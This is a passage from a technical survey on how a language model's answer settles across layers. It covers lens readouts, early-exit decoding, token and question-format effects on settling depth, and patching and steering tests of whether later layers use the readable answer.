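The answer settles at the first layer from which the margin stays above a chosen value. With that value set to zero, the example gives layer 6, because A is ahead at layer 5 and B is ahead from then on. A higher value can only give the same layer or a later one. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) applies such a rule across the tokens of a written response instead of across layers, and requires that the leading answer not change after the model has committed. This requirement matters because the leading answer can change repeatedly, as it did 4.26 times on average in one set of 96 correct responses. However, a margin ignores all other tokens, so one answer counts as ahead even at layers where neither is ranked first, such as layer 1 of the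 example.

### One layer for a whole dataset

All the rules so far give each answer its own depth. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, instead look for one layer per model and dataset. They ran four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. At every layer, they ranked the four options by their logits and averaged the rank of the option that the model finally chose. The hard decision layer is the one with the largest one-layer improvement in this average:

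$$\ell_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_\ell \left[\overline{\text{rank}}_{\ell-1} - \overline{\text{rank}}_\ell\right].$$

The formula printed in their paper has the two terms reversed, so it would select the layer where the average rank worsens most. Their text makes clear that they mean the layer where it improves most.

This rule can pick a layer where most answers do not settle. Suppose that on each of 100 questions the chosen option jumps from rank 3 to rank 1 in a single step. In 40 questions the jump happens at layer 18, and in the other 60 the jumps are spread evenly over the twelve layers 10–17 and 19–22. The average rank then improves by 0.8 at layer 18 and by 0.1 at each of the others. The hard decision layer is 18, although 60% of the answers settled elsewhere. The average may also improve because options move from rank 4 to rank 2 without reaching the top.

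Other dataset-level numbers compare averages between conditions. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tracks a model's preference between the correct answer and a user's wrong opinion, and places a "turning point" near layer 19 of a Llama model, where the curves with and without the opinion diverge. Such a layer can help researchers decide where to intervene, but it can't show how the model reached a particular answer. That requires a likelihood ratio for recall against guessing, which depends on the spread of settling depths in each group. Kim and colleagues report this spread for correct and incorrect answers, alongside the average probability curves.

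### Early exit

Most settling rules compare each layer with the model's output, so they can be applied only after the model has produced it. An early-exit system has to decide whether to stop at a middle layer before the remaining layers have run. It therefore uses a sign of settling, usually confidence, and stops at the first layer where this sign passes a threshold.

Stopping early can improve an answer as well as save computation. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, added classifiers to the middle layers of image-recognition networks. In 50% of the images that the networks misclassified, a classifier before the last layer had predicted the correct class. Some of these early answers may have been lucky, since a prediction that keeps changing has several chances to hit the right class. Letting confident predictions exit early cut average computation by more than 50%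 and preserved accuracy. Settling depth can't show that a correct answer was lost, because it only tracks the final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In the ten-layer example, if A is right and B is wrong, every top-token rule still gives only the layer at which B settled.

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, brought confidence-based exits to text generation with an 8-layer version of T5, a model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They tested three signs of settling:

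- the gap between the two highest token probabilities
- the similarity between the states after two successive layers
- the output of a small classifier trained to predict whether the current top token is the final one

The probability gap saved the most decoder layers, and the speedups reached about a factor of three. An "oracle" provided an estimate of the most that a perfect exit signal could save. It is given the final token and exits at the first layer that predicts it. On news summaries, it used an average of only 1.53 of the 8 decoder layers, with almost no loss of quality.

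First match is the right rule for saving computation. An oracle that stops at layer 3 of the ten-layer example outputs B, so it doesn't matter that the model would have switched to A at layer 5. A real system, without access to the final answer, might have stopped at layer 2 and output A.

Other early work looked for signs of settling that took less compute to detect or were better calibrated. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) used patterns in the MLP updates to predict that the top token would no longer change. *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023) set the threshold based on how often a shallow layer's token agreed with the full model's.

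Ordinary language models leave less room for early exit than this T5 did. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) followed Llama1-7B as it completed a Python function. A token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average, so even a perfect predictor of when to exit could have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The word "for" at the start of a loop, which looks easy to predict, took all 32 layers. The word "range" was the top prediction as early as layer 7, but the model switched to other tokens between layers 22 and 26 before returning to it.

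### Where early exit stands in 2026

Newer models seem to leave even less room to skip layers. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested several models with an oracle that exits once a layer's logits are similar enough to the final ones. They chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while keeping the accuracy loss to about five percentage points. On MMLU, Llama2-7B could skip 4.69% of its layers, Llama3-8B 0.18% and Qwen2-7B none. The best result was 7.26%, for GPT-OSS-20B.

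Wei and colleagues conclude that early exit is becoming less useful with each generation, but the trend in their own score for a model's suitability is less uniform. For each layer, the score combines the share of layers skipped with the similarity to the output, and the results are averaged over all layers. Llama2-7B scores 0.52 and Llama3-8B 0.46, but the newer Qwen3-8B scores 0.51 and GPT-OSS-20B 0.59. The oracle is also not a true upper limit, because it requires the logits as a whole to be similar to the final ones, when the right top token would be enough, and it decodes the middle layers without any trained correction.

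A trained readout makes a large difference. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, compared two readouts halfway through Qwen2.5-0.5B, counting a token as acceptable if it was among the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the full model's probability. Applying the model's own unembedding directly gave acceptable tokens at most 1.4% of the time, while applying a trained matrix first gave them 61–78% of the time. The similarity between successive states, one of the signs that Schuster and colleagues had tried, barely correlated with acceptability (rank correlation between −0.12 and 0.11), so a state that has stopped changing is not evidence of a settled prediction.

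Kaplan then let tokens exit at layer 14 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B when the readout's confidence passed a threshold, set separately for each kind of text so that 90% of the tokens that exited early were acceptable. The threshold needed was 0.30 on arithmetic word problems, where 96% of tokens could exit, and 0.98 on explanations in Chinese, where only 8% could. The same confidence at the same layer can therefore indicate very different reliability on different kinds of text, which is also a problem for settling depths based on a fixed threshold.

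An average over all the tokens in a response can hide wrong answers. Three models each solved 60 of 60 arithmetic problems when run in full. With exits at half depth and a threshold of 0.7, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 10, Qwen2.5-7B 12 and Llama-3.1-8B 28. The average still looked excellent, because perhaps five of the roughly 200 tokens in a response carried the answer, and errors in those five hardly affected it. A settling depth averaged over a whole response has the same weakness, because it mostly describes the routine words around the answer.

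The practical gains are modest. At a threshold of 0.85, Kaplan estimates speedups of 1.13 to 1.38 times for Qwen2.5-7B, and cites reported speedups of 1.71 to 2.16 times on mathematics and code for a method called River-LLM. The confidence check uses up part of the saving, since it takes as much computation as five layers in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. *SPAR-K* (2026) similarly reports that in models that generate speech, the computation spent on a check is wasted when the check fails. The systems also have to run the remaining layers whenever confidence is low. When Kaplan made every token exit halfway through a 24-layer model, the text typically became incoherent after about eight tokens.

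*Lexical Reference Frames* measures how many fewer layers can be skipped when the exit layer must be chosen without knowing the final token. In one of its tests, the logit lens's top token matched the final token throughout the last 11% of layers on average, but an exit based on confidence could skip only 4%.

### Why training for early exit changes the settling depth

Ordinary training scores only the output of the last layer. It gives the model no reason to finish a prediction early or to keep its middle states readable by the unembedding. Training for early exit adds a reason. In LayerSkip, the training loss includes the error of the tokens read from the middle layers:

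$$J = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell \, \text{CE}(p_\ell, y),$$

where $y$ is the actual next token, CE is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_\ell(y)$, and the weights $w_\ell$ are larger for later layers. Every layer now earns a lower loss by putting the right token on top. Elhoushi and colleagues also skip layers at random during training, the later ones more often, so that the model learns to rely on them less. Schuster and colleagues had likewise trained their T5 with a loss at every layer, which helps explain why it needed so few. Its encoder had also processed the whole input before the decoder started, so the 1.53 layers understate the computation behind each token.

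Elhoushi and colleagues found that the additional training sharply lowered perplexity in the middle layers. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. On Wikipedia text, it fell from 1,900 to 8.12 at layer 16 of Llama2-7B and stayed at 4.3 at the last layer. In Llama3-8B, the middle-layer figure fell from 110,000 to 12.2. A lens applied to the retrained model will therefore show many answers settling at earlier layers, even where the final output is the same.

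This can happen because the model finishes the work earlier, or because it does the same work at the same layers but writes its results in coordinates that the unembedding can read. Kaplan's comparison suggests that coordinates alone can account for much of such a gap, because a trained matrix made a middle layer readable without changing the model. A researcher could separate the two explanations by fitting a tuned lens to the model before and after the additional training. If the settling depths still differed, a change of coordinates alone would be an unlikely explanation.

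Retraining shifted factual answers to earlier layers much less than it shifted predictions of ordinary text. On Natural Questions, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, the retrained Llama2-7B answered 4.07% of questions correctly from layer 16, up from 0.06% before retraining, compared with 23.2% from its last layer. Most of its correct answers still depended on the second half of the network.

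Training without an exit loss can also change the settling depth. Wei and colleagues found that late in pretraining, the middle layers of Pythia-12B became less similar to the output, and that the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B aligned with its final logits later than the base version did. So if a tuned model settles on an answer later than its base model, the delay could be a general effect of the tuning. Researchers would need to check whether the delay is larger for the kind of answer they are studying.

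## How the token and the question format move the settling layer

A rare name can settle later than a common word even if the model reached both in the same way. In multiple-choice questions, the model can reach two option letters by different processes and still settle on them at the same layer. These effects of token and format are often larger than the differences researchers look for when they study recall or sycophancy, so researchers have to rule them out before comparing settling layers.

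### Common words appear early

Gupta and colleagues gave four models the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and used a tuned lens to find the top-ranked token after every layer. They also counted how often each token occurs in Wikipedia, where the ten most common make up about a quarter of the text. At layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among these ten, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions.

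Most of these early predictions change by the final layer, including almost 80% of those from the ten most common tokens and nearly all of those from outside the hundred most common. These figures imply that token frequency strongly affects settling depth. If 75% of layer-1 predictions are very common tokens and a fifth of those match the final token, the first-match rule assigns a depth of 1 to about 15% of all predictions because a common token matched. These matches make up nearly half of the cases in which the model's final output is one of the ten most common tokens, whereas rarer tokens almost never match so early.

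Word class shows the same pattern. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, the token the model finally predicted first ranked top at around layer 5 on average if it was a determiner such as "the", and close to layer 20 if it was a noun, verb or adjective. Gupta and colleagues attribute such gaps to harder predictions needing more layers, but function words are also among the most common tokens, so it is hard to tell here whether difficulty or frequency explains the gap.

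### When an early match is only a default

A readout always ranks some token first, even when the state contains almost no information about the answer. That token is then a common word, which may match the final token by coincidence.

The guess is partly informed by the prompt. "The" makes up 4–5% of the text, so a lens that always showed "the" would be right far less often than one time in five. At layer 1 the residual stream already contains the last word of the prompt, and guessing "the" after "of" is a good guess that requires only knowledge of which words tend to follow which.

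It is less clear how much of this default comes from the model rather than the lens. To test this, Gupta and colleagues retrained the tuned lens for Pythia-6.9B with the influence of "the" on the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers, so its dominance in the lens's training probably isn't why it appears. They also argue that a biased lens would favor common tokens at every layer, but these tokens dominate only the early ones. This argument is weaker, because a lens would fall back on common tokens only where the state gives it little information.

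The model's output step causes some of the push towards common words. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) reports that in BERT and GPT-2, a constant in this step raises the probability of frequent words and lowers that of rare ones. A lens that reuses the step adds the same constant at every layer. The constant can't be the whole explanation, because Llama models also favour common words in their early layers, though their RMSNorm adds no constant.

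Wherever the default comes from, a researcher can detect it by checking how often a layer shows the token when the model finally outputs a different one. If layer 1 shows "the" for 30% of the prompts where the model outputs "the" and for 25% of the others, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so the early match is almost no evidence that the model had settled on its answer by then.

Models also have default answers to multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B favoured option A, and when the task was to label a text positive or negative, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. A guess of A could therefore settle early and a guess of D late, even if the model had no better grounds for one than the other.

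The same word can still settle at different layers. In an example from *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, GPT2-XL predicts "artist" at two positions in the same text. The prediction settles at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". Comparing only identical one-word answers would therefore still leave differences in settling layer to explain.

### Answer length and language

Gupta and colleagues also asked the models for facts whose answers take one, two or three tokens, and analyzed the correct answers. In three-token answers from Pythia-6.9B, such as "New York City", the first token reached the top rank at about layer 27 on average, the second at about 20 and the third at about 12. Once the model has written "New York", "City" is easy to predict, so the layer at which a later token settles is weak evidence of how the model found the fact.

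Even the first tokens of answers are not directly comparable, because the layer at which they settle varies with the length of the answer. Single-token answers first became the top-ranked token at around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, but the first tokens of longer answers did so at around layer 25 in both. Gupta and colleagues suggest that longer answers settle later because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. Word frequency could also contribute, because common words tend to have their own token. When the models recalled a wrong fact, the gap between single-token and longer answers disappeared. The difference in depth between right and wrong answers must therefore depend on answer length, and a study that mixes lengths could find a large or a small difference.

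The language of the answer also matters. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used activation patching, which replaces a state in one run of a model with the state from another to see whether the output changes. For sentences that a model translates well in one direction and poorly in another, they copied the state at the last position from the good run into the poor one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a good translation of a different sentence.

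At layer 16 of the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B, both kinds of state switched the output to English equally well. At that layer the copied state evidently supplied a signal for English but nothing specific to the sentence. One layer later, the state from the same sentence began to work better than the control. A specific language other than English took effect only much later. The order was the same in two other models:

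| Model | Layers | English default | Content of the sentence | Specific other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The last column is the least certain because it comes from pairs of closely related languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, and in Gemma the patch changed the language of at most 12% of the outputs for these pairs. Still, the results suggest that a Norwegian answer could settle several layers after an English one even if the model finds the content of both at the same layer.

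Qian and Scherrer repeated the test on multiple-choice questions about short passages, using questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Copying the state from the correct run gave accuracy of 22% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying a state from a different question never raised accuracy much above 25%. Content thus became available at the same layer in translation and reading comprehension, which suggests that this layer depends more on the model than on the question.

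### One layer for nearly every multiple-choice question

The results of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal point the same way. Their hard decision layer is the one where the average rank of the finally chosen option improves most. They compared everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA), science questions that combine several facts (QASC), and two harder collections, MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level SuperGPQA, with 100 questions from each:

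| Model | Layers | Hard decision layer: first three datasets | Hard decision layer: SuperGPQA | CommonsenseQA accuracy: before, after, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 25 | 25 | 0.26, 0.87, 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 18 | 23 | 0.24, 0.63, 0.80 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 40 | 32 | 33 | 0.30, 0.56, 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 20 | 20 | 0.45, 0.68, 0.76 |

The paper's captions are inconsistent about whether the "before" and "after" accuracies are for the two layers on either side of the jump or are averages over all earlier and later layers. The ranks are clearer. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen's final answer had an average rank of 2.42 among the options at layer 24, close to the 2.5 expected from a random order. At layer 25 the average was 1.01, so 99 of the 100 final answers ranked first and one ranked second.

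Qwen's answers to the hardest questions settled at the same layer. Its final accuracy was 86% on CommonsenseQA and 41% on SuperGPQA. If Qwen picked one of the four options at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 81% of the CommonsenseQA answers and 21% of the SuperGPQA answers. Most of its SuperGPQA answers would then be guesses, yet the average rank of the chosen option still improved from 2.22 to 1.05 at layer 25. In this model and format, recalled and guessed answers are hard to tell apart by their settling layer, because nearly all of them have settled by the same layer and Qwen rarely shows a preference before it.

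Llama fits this pattern less well. On MMLU-Pro, the average rank improved only from 2.72 to 1.97 at layer 18, which means many answers settled later. Those answers settled at different layers, and some of that variation could reflect how the model reached them.

The hard decision layer also hardly moved when the researchers changed the questions or the model:

- **Number of options.** With three, four or five options on QASC, it stayed at layer 25 in Qwen and layer 18 in Llama.
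- **Label style.** It was the same for letters, Arabic numerals and Roman numerals. But with Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy was 0.57 after the jump and 0.77 at the end, compared with 0.70 and 0.72 with letters. Many answers evidently still changed after layer 25.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training on 8,000 to 10,000 questions from each dataset left the layer unchanged in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, Llama on SuperGPQA, it moved from 23 to 18. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal nevertheless call the layer invariant to fine-tuning. The exception may be noise, because the jump was small and the sample had only 100 questions.

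They interpret the hard decision layer as the point where the model commits to an answer. But they tracked only the logits of the option labels, so the jump in those logits shows when the label becomes readable. The model could have chosen the option earlier and looked up its label at that layer.

### Choosing an option and finding its letter

Some models can do the first of these steps without the second. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) scored DeepMind's Chinchilla models on MMLU both by answer letter and by comparing the probabilities of the answer texts. The 7-billion-parameter model got 26% right by letter, hardly better than chance, but 32% by text. The 70-billion-parameter model got 68% by letter and 65% by text. In the larger model, the researchers found attention heads that attend from the last position to the letter of the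 correct option and copy it to the output.

The best evidence that this lookup sets the settling layer comes from a task that requires no knowledge. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, asked models questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" with four lettered options. They then moved the correct option to another place in the list and copied the last position's state from one version of the question into the other. In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, the state after layer 24 was key to switching the letter, both on this task and on HellaSwag, a very different task that involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The key layers were similarly consistent across tasks in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. These results cover only questions that the models answered correctly.

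Olmo settled on an answer later when the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X instead of A, B, C and D. Its middle layers first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, even though those letters were not in the prompt. Q, Z, R and X took over only at layer 29, whereas the key layer for A, B, C and D was layer 24. This did not happen with the labels 1 to 4. But when Wiegreffe and colleagues copied states from a lettered prompt into a numbered one, leaving the correct option in the same place, layer 29 was again a key layer. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the chosen option in the list and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position.

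*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts inside models, directly tests this separation. Suppose the correct option is second in a list labelled A to D, and third in another list labelled W to Z. If a researcher copies only the position from the second run into the first, the model should answer C, the third label in its own list. If the researcher copies only the letter, it should answer Y. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the method with the best average performance led Llama-3.1 to give the expected answer in 74% of cases when copying the position and 88% when copying the letter, averaged over layers. The two signals are therefore at least partly separate.

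The model may even choose the option before it reaches the last position. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (*When Models Decide and When They Bind*, 2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, also with ARC-Easy. At the line break after the last option, probes on the middle layers could already identify the winning option. When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place, these probes still identified the option's position but not its new letter. Probes on the late layers at "Answer: (" identified the new letter but no longer the position.

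If the model chooses its answer while it reads the options, a lens at the last position mostly measures when the model looks up the letter, and any difference between recalling and guessing may have occurred several tokens earlier. But Wong and colleagues found only weak causal evidence that the model chooses this early. Copying the signal the probes had found changed the output strongly at the final bracket but hardly at all at the line break.

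An answer letter decoded from a model's internal states can also be just the letter the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a classifier trained to recover the final answer letter from the states of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B during its written reasoning. In 432 cases, the model was about to mention an option it did not finally choose and had not yet mentioned its final answer. In these cases, the classifier gave the option about to be mentioned 79% of the time and the final answer only 30% of the time, close to the accuracy of always guessing the most common letter. Researchers who decode letters partway through a model's reasoning therefore need to check what the model writes next.

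### What a fair comparison holds constant

For multiple-choice questions, the prompt template, label style and token position of the readout should be the same for all answers. Each letter should also be as common among guessed answers as among recalled ones, which is unlikely to happen by itself. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that when reordering the options changes a model's answers, those answers lean towards the letters the model prefers. Unstable answers are more likely to be guesses, so guesses probably include more of these letters. If the preferred letters also settle early, guesses will appear to settle early for a reason unrelated to guessing. One remedy is to ask each question four times with the correct option in a different position each time, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did, and to compare only answers with the same letter.

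The color-copying task could serve as a baseline because it shows the layer at which a letter appears when the model needs no knowledge beyond the prompt. If recalled and guessed answers both settle at that layer, the measurement reflects only the format.

Free-form answers avoid multiple-choice letters, but researchers still have to control for the word, its place in the answer and the language. They could compare "Paris" as the capital of France with "Paris" as the capital of an invented country, when the model gives that answer to both. The answer token would then be the same, as would the wording of the question apart from the country's name. The model's final confidence in the two answers would still have to match.

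Some regularities in settling don't depend on learned knowledge. In GPT2-XL, the top-ranked token tends to settle before the second, the second before the third, and so on. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* reports the same tendency, down to the fourth rank, in a copy of the model with random weights. Such a copy can't recall anything, so a pattern that also appears there is not evidence of recall.

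## Whether later layers use the answer that can be read out

A lens or a probe can find an answer in a middle layer even if later layers don't use it. To test whether they do, researchers change the state at that layer and check whether the output changes with it. On short factual questions, changes made in early layers almost never produce the intended answer, but changes made close to the last layer usually do. These tests help locate the layer from which an answer can affect the output. They don't show how the model reached the answer, because they can give the same result for a recalled answer and a guessed one.

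### Why a readable answer may have no effect

Each layer multiplies the residual stream by weight matrices and responds only to the directions those matrices pick up. A probe has its own weights, so it can rely on a direction that no later layer uses. Suppose that one coordinate of the state at layer 12 is 1 when the answer is "Paris" and 0 when it is "Rome". A probe can read the answer perfectly from this coordinate. If the later layers give it a weight of zero, changing the coordinate from 1 to 0 leaves the output practically the same.

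Models can leave readable information unused. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer found the correct value in 73.9% of the trials that the model got wrong, compared with about 2% by chance. The last layer's state contained the value, but not in a form that gave it the highest score at the unembedding.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through eight stages of training. From the first stage, after 1,000 steps, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly. Xun then added the probe's direction to the state, a method called steering. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, this changed the answer's score no more than random directions did. Early on, the models could barely do the tasks, so there was little behavior to steer. But steering had no clear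 effect even at the last stage, when the largest model's own scores separated right from wrong answers fairly well.

Later layers may still use a piece of information when steering along one direction fails, because they may read it from another direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a state into many features, to study a probe for true and false statements. Removing the features closest to the probe's direction seldom changed the model's behavior. Removing features chosen for both their closeness to that direction and how active they were changed it in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often.

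Information can also be readable at a position that no longer affects the prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layers, probes on the image patches showing the objects read the count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the states there no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the states of the same patches did change the prediction, even though the count was hard to read from them.

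### How activation patching works

Activation patching, which Qian and Scherrer used, tests a whole state instead of one direction. A researcher saves the state at one layer and position while the model processes a donor prompt. The researcher then runs the model on a recipient prompt with a different answer, replaces the state at the same layer and position with the saved one, and checks whether the model now outputs the donor prompt's answer.

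*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) applies this to a 28-layer language model that chooses moves in a board game. The researchers used 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves. They copied the last-position state at layer 25 from one board, the donor, to the other. The model then chose the donor board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without copying. A state from an unrelated board produced that move in only 12 cases, so the effect depended on what the donor state contained. Copying the state at layers 13, 17 or 21 changed nothing.

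Researchers can also work in the opposite direction and damage a run that would have succeeded. In *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), they add noise to the subject of a question, save the resulting states, and insert one of them into an undisturbed run. The effect at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ is the fall in the correct answer's probability:

$$\text{IE}(i, \ell) = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{patched}}^{(i,\ell)}.$$

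If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the effect is 0.5. This version tests whether the original state was necessary, while copying a donor's answer tests whether the donor state is enough to produce that answer.

A successful patch near the end is weak evidence that later layers use the answer. After the last layer, only the normalization and the unembedding remain, and both work on one position at a time, so copying the entire last-position state there must reproduce the donor's next token. The earliest layer at which the patch works is more informative.

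A patch at an early layer can fail for two reasons. The answer may not have reached that position yet, or later attention layers may have overwritten it with information from the rest of the recipient's prompt, which the patch leaves in place. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports that in three vision-language models, patching at the layers that encode the answer did not flip the final predictions. Those states alone were therefore not enough to change the output, but the models may still have used them.

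### A sentiment label in a multiple-choice run

Gupta and colleagues used patching to test their claim that models first collect the valid options and then choose between them. In the donor prompts, they asked Pythia-6.9B to label a text positive or negative. The recipient prompts were MMLU questions with options A to D. They copied the state at the last position from the donor to the recipient, one layer at a time, and recorded which set of labels the output came from.

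The model still answered with one of the four letters when the patch was in the early layers, but when the patch came after a transition point, it answered "positive" or "negative", neither of which the question offered. The later layers could evidently still recover the right kind of label from the rest of the MMLU prompt when the patch came before the transition, but they did not when it came after.

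The transition also matched a prediction from the tuned lens in three of the four models, GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B. The predicted layer was the first where the top-ranked tokens were exactly the valid options. In Llama3-8B, this layer came too late because the model's middle layers ranked close variants, such as "neutral" or a lowercase letter, among the top tokens.

The match is good evidence that a lens can track a change that matters to the output, because the patching doesn't use the lens. But the change is in which set of labels the model uses, not in which label it chooses. A model that output "positive" after every late patch, whatever the donor text, would give the same result. To find when the answer is settled, researchers would have to check from which layer positive and negative donor texts produce different labels. That layer may differ from the one where the set of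 labels changes, since Qian and Scherrer found that a copied state could switch the output to English one layer before it transferred the content of the sentence.

### Moving a state from one answer to another

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, tested specific answers. He asked four instruction-tuned models 2,256 factual questions, such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" The questions have only 62 possible answers (24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports), so each answer fits many questions. For every answer $a$ and every layer, Rana averaged the last-position states $h_q$ of the questions $Q_a$ to which the model gave that answer, whether or not it was correct:

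$$c_a = \frac{1}{|Q_a|} \sum_{q \in Q_a} h_q.$$

This average is the answer's centroid. Rana built the centroids from questions about half of the subjects and tested them on questions about the other half. An answer is readable at a layer if the state there is closer to the answer's centroid than to the centroid of any other answer of the same kind. The onset layer is the first layer where the share of readable answers reaches the halfway point between chance and its peak.

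| Model | Layers | Onset layer (depth) | Readable: layer before, onset, peak | Wrong answers corrected by a move at 90% of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 (47%) | 32%, 71%, 94% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 (71%) | 28%, 67%, 92% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 (62%) | 35%, 83%, 92% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 (62%) | 35%, 74%, 86% | 83% |

Readability jumps within a single layer in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the jump comes close to layer 14, where Qian and Scherrer's patches began to transfer the content of a sentence. Before the jump, readability is well above the 6–8% that Rana measured with shuffled answers, and above the 11–18% that can be reached from the spelling of the question alone.

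The onset layer, like the hard decision layer, describes a model and a set of questions as a whole rather than each answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, at least 23% of the answers become readable only after the onset layer. The jump is smaller for sports (7 to 19 percentage points) than for the other kinds of answer (41 to 52). The states keep gathering around their centroids for several layers after the jump.

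To test whether the models use the centroids, Rana took 121 to 233 wrongly answered questions per model and changed the state at one layer:

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}}).$$

The move adds the average difference between the right answer and the one the model gave, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. It corrected 0–1% of the wrong answers before the onset and 83–97% at 90% of the depth. At that depth, random moves of the same length changed 14–34% of the replies but produced the right answer in only 2–4% of cases. Moves to a third answer of the same kind produced that answer 82–95% of the time, so the effect wasn't specific to right answers.

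The centroids lie further apart in later layers, so the moves grow from 3–5% of the state's length at 20% of the depth to 42–49% at 90%. Rana therefore compared moves of similar size on either side of the onset. At the last tested depth before the onset, a full move measured 5–8% of the state's length and corrected 0–1% of the wrong answers. At the first tested depth at or after the onset, half a move measured 6–8% and corrected 4–16%. In Llama-3.2-1B, he also enlarged the early moves. A move of 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of the wrong answers at the onset layer but at most 2% before it. Even a move of 44% corrected no more than 4% before the onset, the same as a random move of that size.

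Size therefore doesn't explain why the early moves fail. Rana suggests that the answer may reach the last position only at the onset and overwrite anything added earlier, but he did not test this. The comparison also suggests that influence builds up more gradually than readability. Most answers can be read out at the onset, but a small move just after it corrects only a few.

Rana notes that the late moves might write the answer directly into the state. At 90% of the depth in Llama-3.1-8B, about three layers remain, and the difference between two centroids probably includes the output directions of the two answer words. Adding that difference to the state would then raise the right word's score even if the later layers did not use the centroid. When Rana removed the output directions of all answer names from the states, the centroids still identified the answer as well as before. Repeating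 the moves without those directions would show whether the late moves need them to succeed.

Ruscio and Thompson took factual questions that models with 1 to 8 billion parameters had answered wrongly, and edited the final state to give the correct first token the support it typically has in successful answers. In most of the models, this made that token the top prediction in the majority of failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, though. The edit also reveals little about what caused the errors, because it acts directly on the token's score and would work whatever the cause.

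A centroid could also represent a plan to say a word, in a form that the unembedding can't yet decode. Rana's tests can't distinguish such a plan from a settled answer, because the answer is the next thing the model writes. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* showed that, in written reasoning, a classifier can detect the candidate the model is about to mention rather than the model's final answer. But in a test of Qwen3-8B with different questions and a different classifier, the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate mentioned.

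### Removing the answer's direction

Li and colleagues tried the reverse test on models that reason in writing. Instead of adding an answer, they took the unembedding direction of the correct answer's token, $\hat{d}$, and subtracted the state's component along it:

$$h' = h - \alpha (h \cdot \hat{d})\, \hat{d}.$$

They then let the model generate a new response and counted how often its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They tested 60 problems per setting with the 7-billion-parameter models and 20 with the 32-billion-parameter ones. The largest effects were on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and on a planning task that requires finding a path through a graph (ProsQA):

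| Model | Task | 50% of depth | 75% | 86% | 93–97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 7% | 7% | 23% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | ProsQA | 38% | 25% | 27% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | ProsQA | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | MATH-500 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

On a set of graduate-level science questions, the change never exceeded 10%. Averaged over all three tasks and four layers, it was between 8% and 19% for each model. The results don't show a consistent layer from which the answer matters, since the effect in the same 32-billion-parameter model peaks at 86% of the depth on one task and at 50% on the other. The 55% figure comes from only 20 problems, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 34% to 74%.

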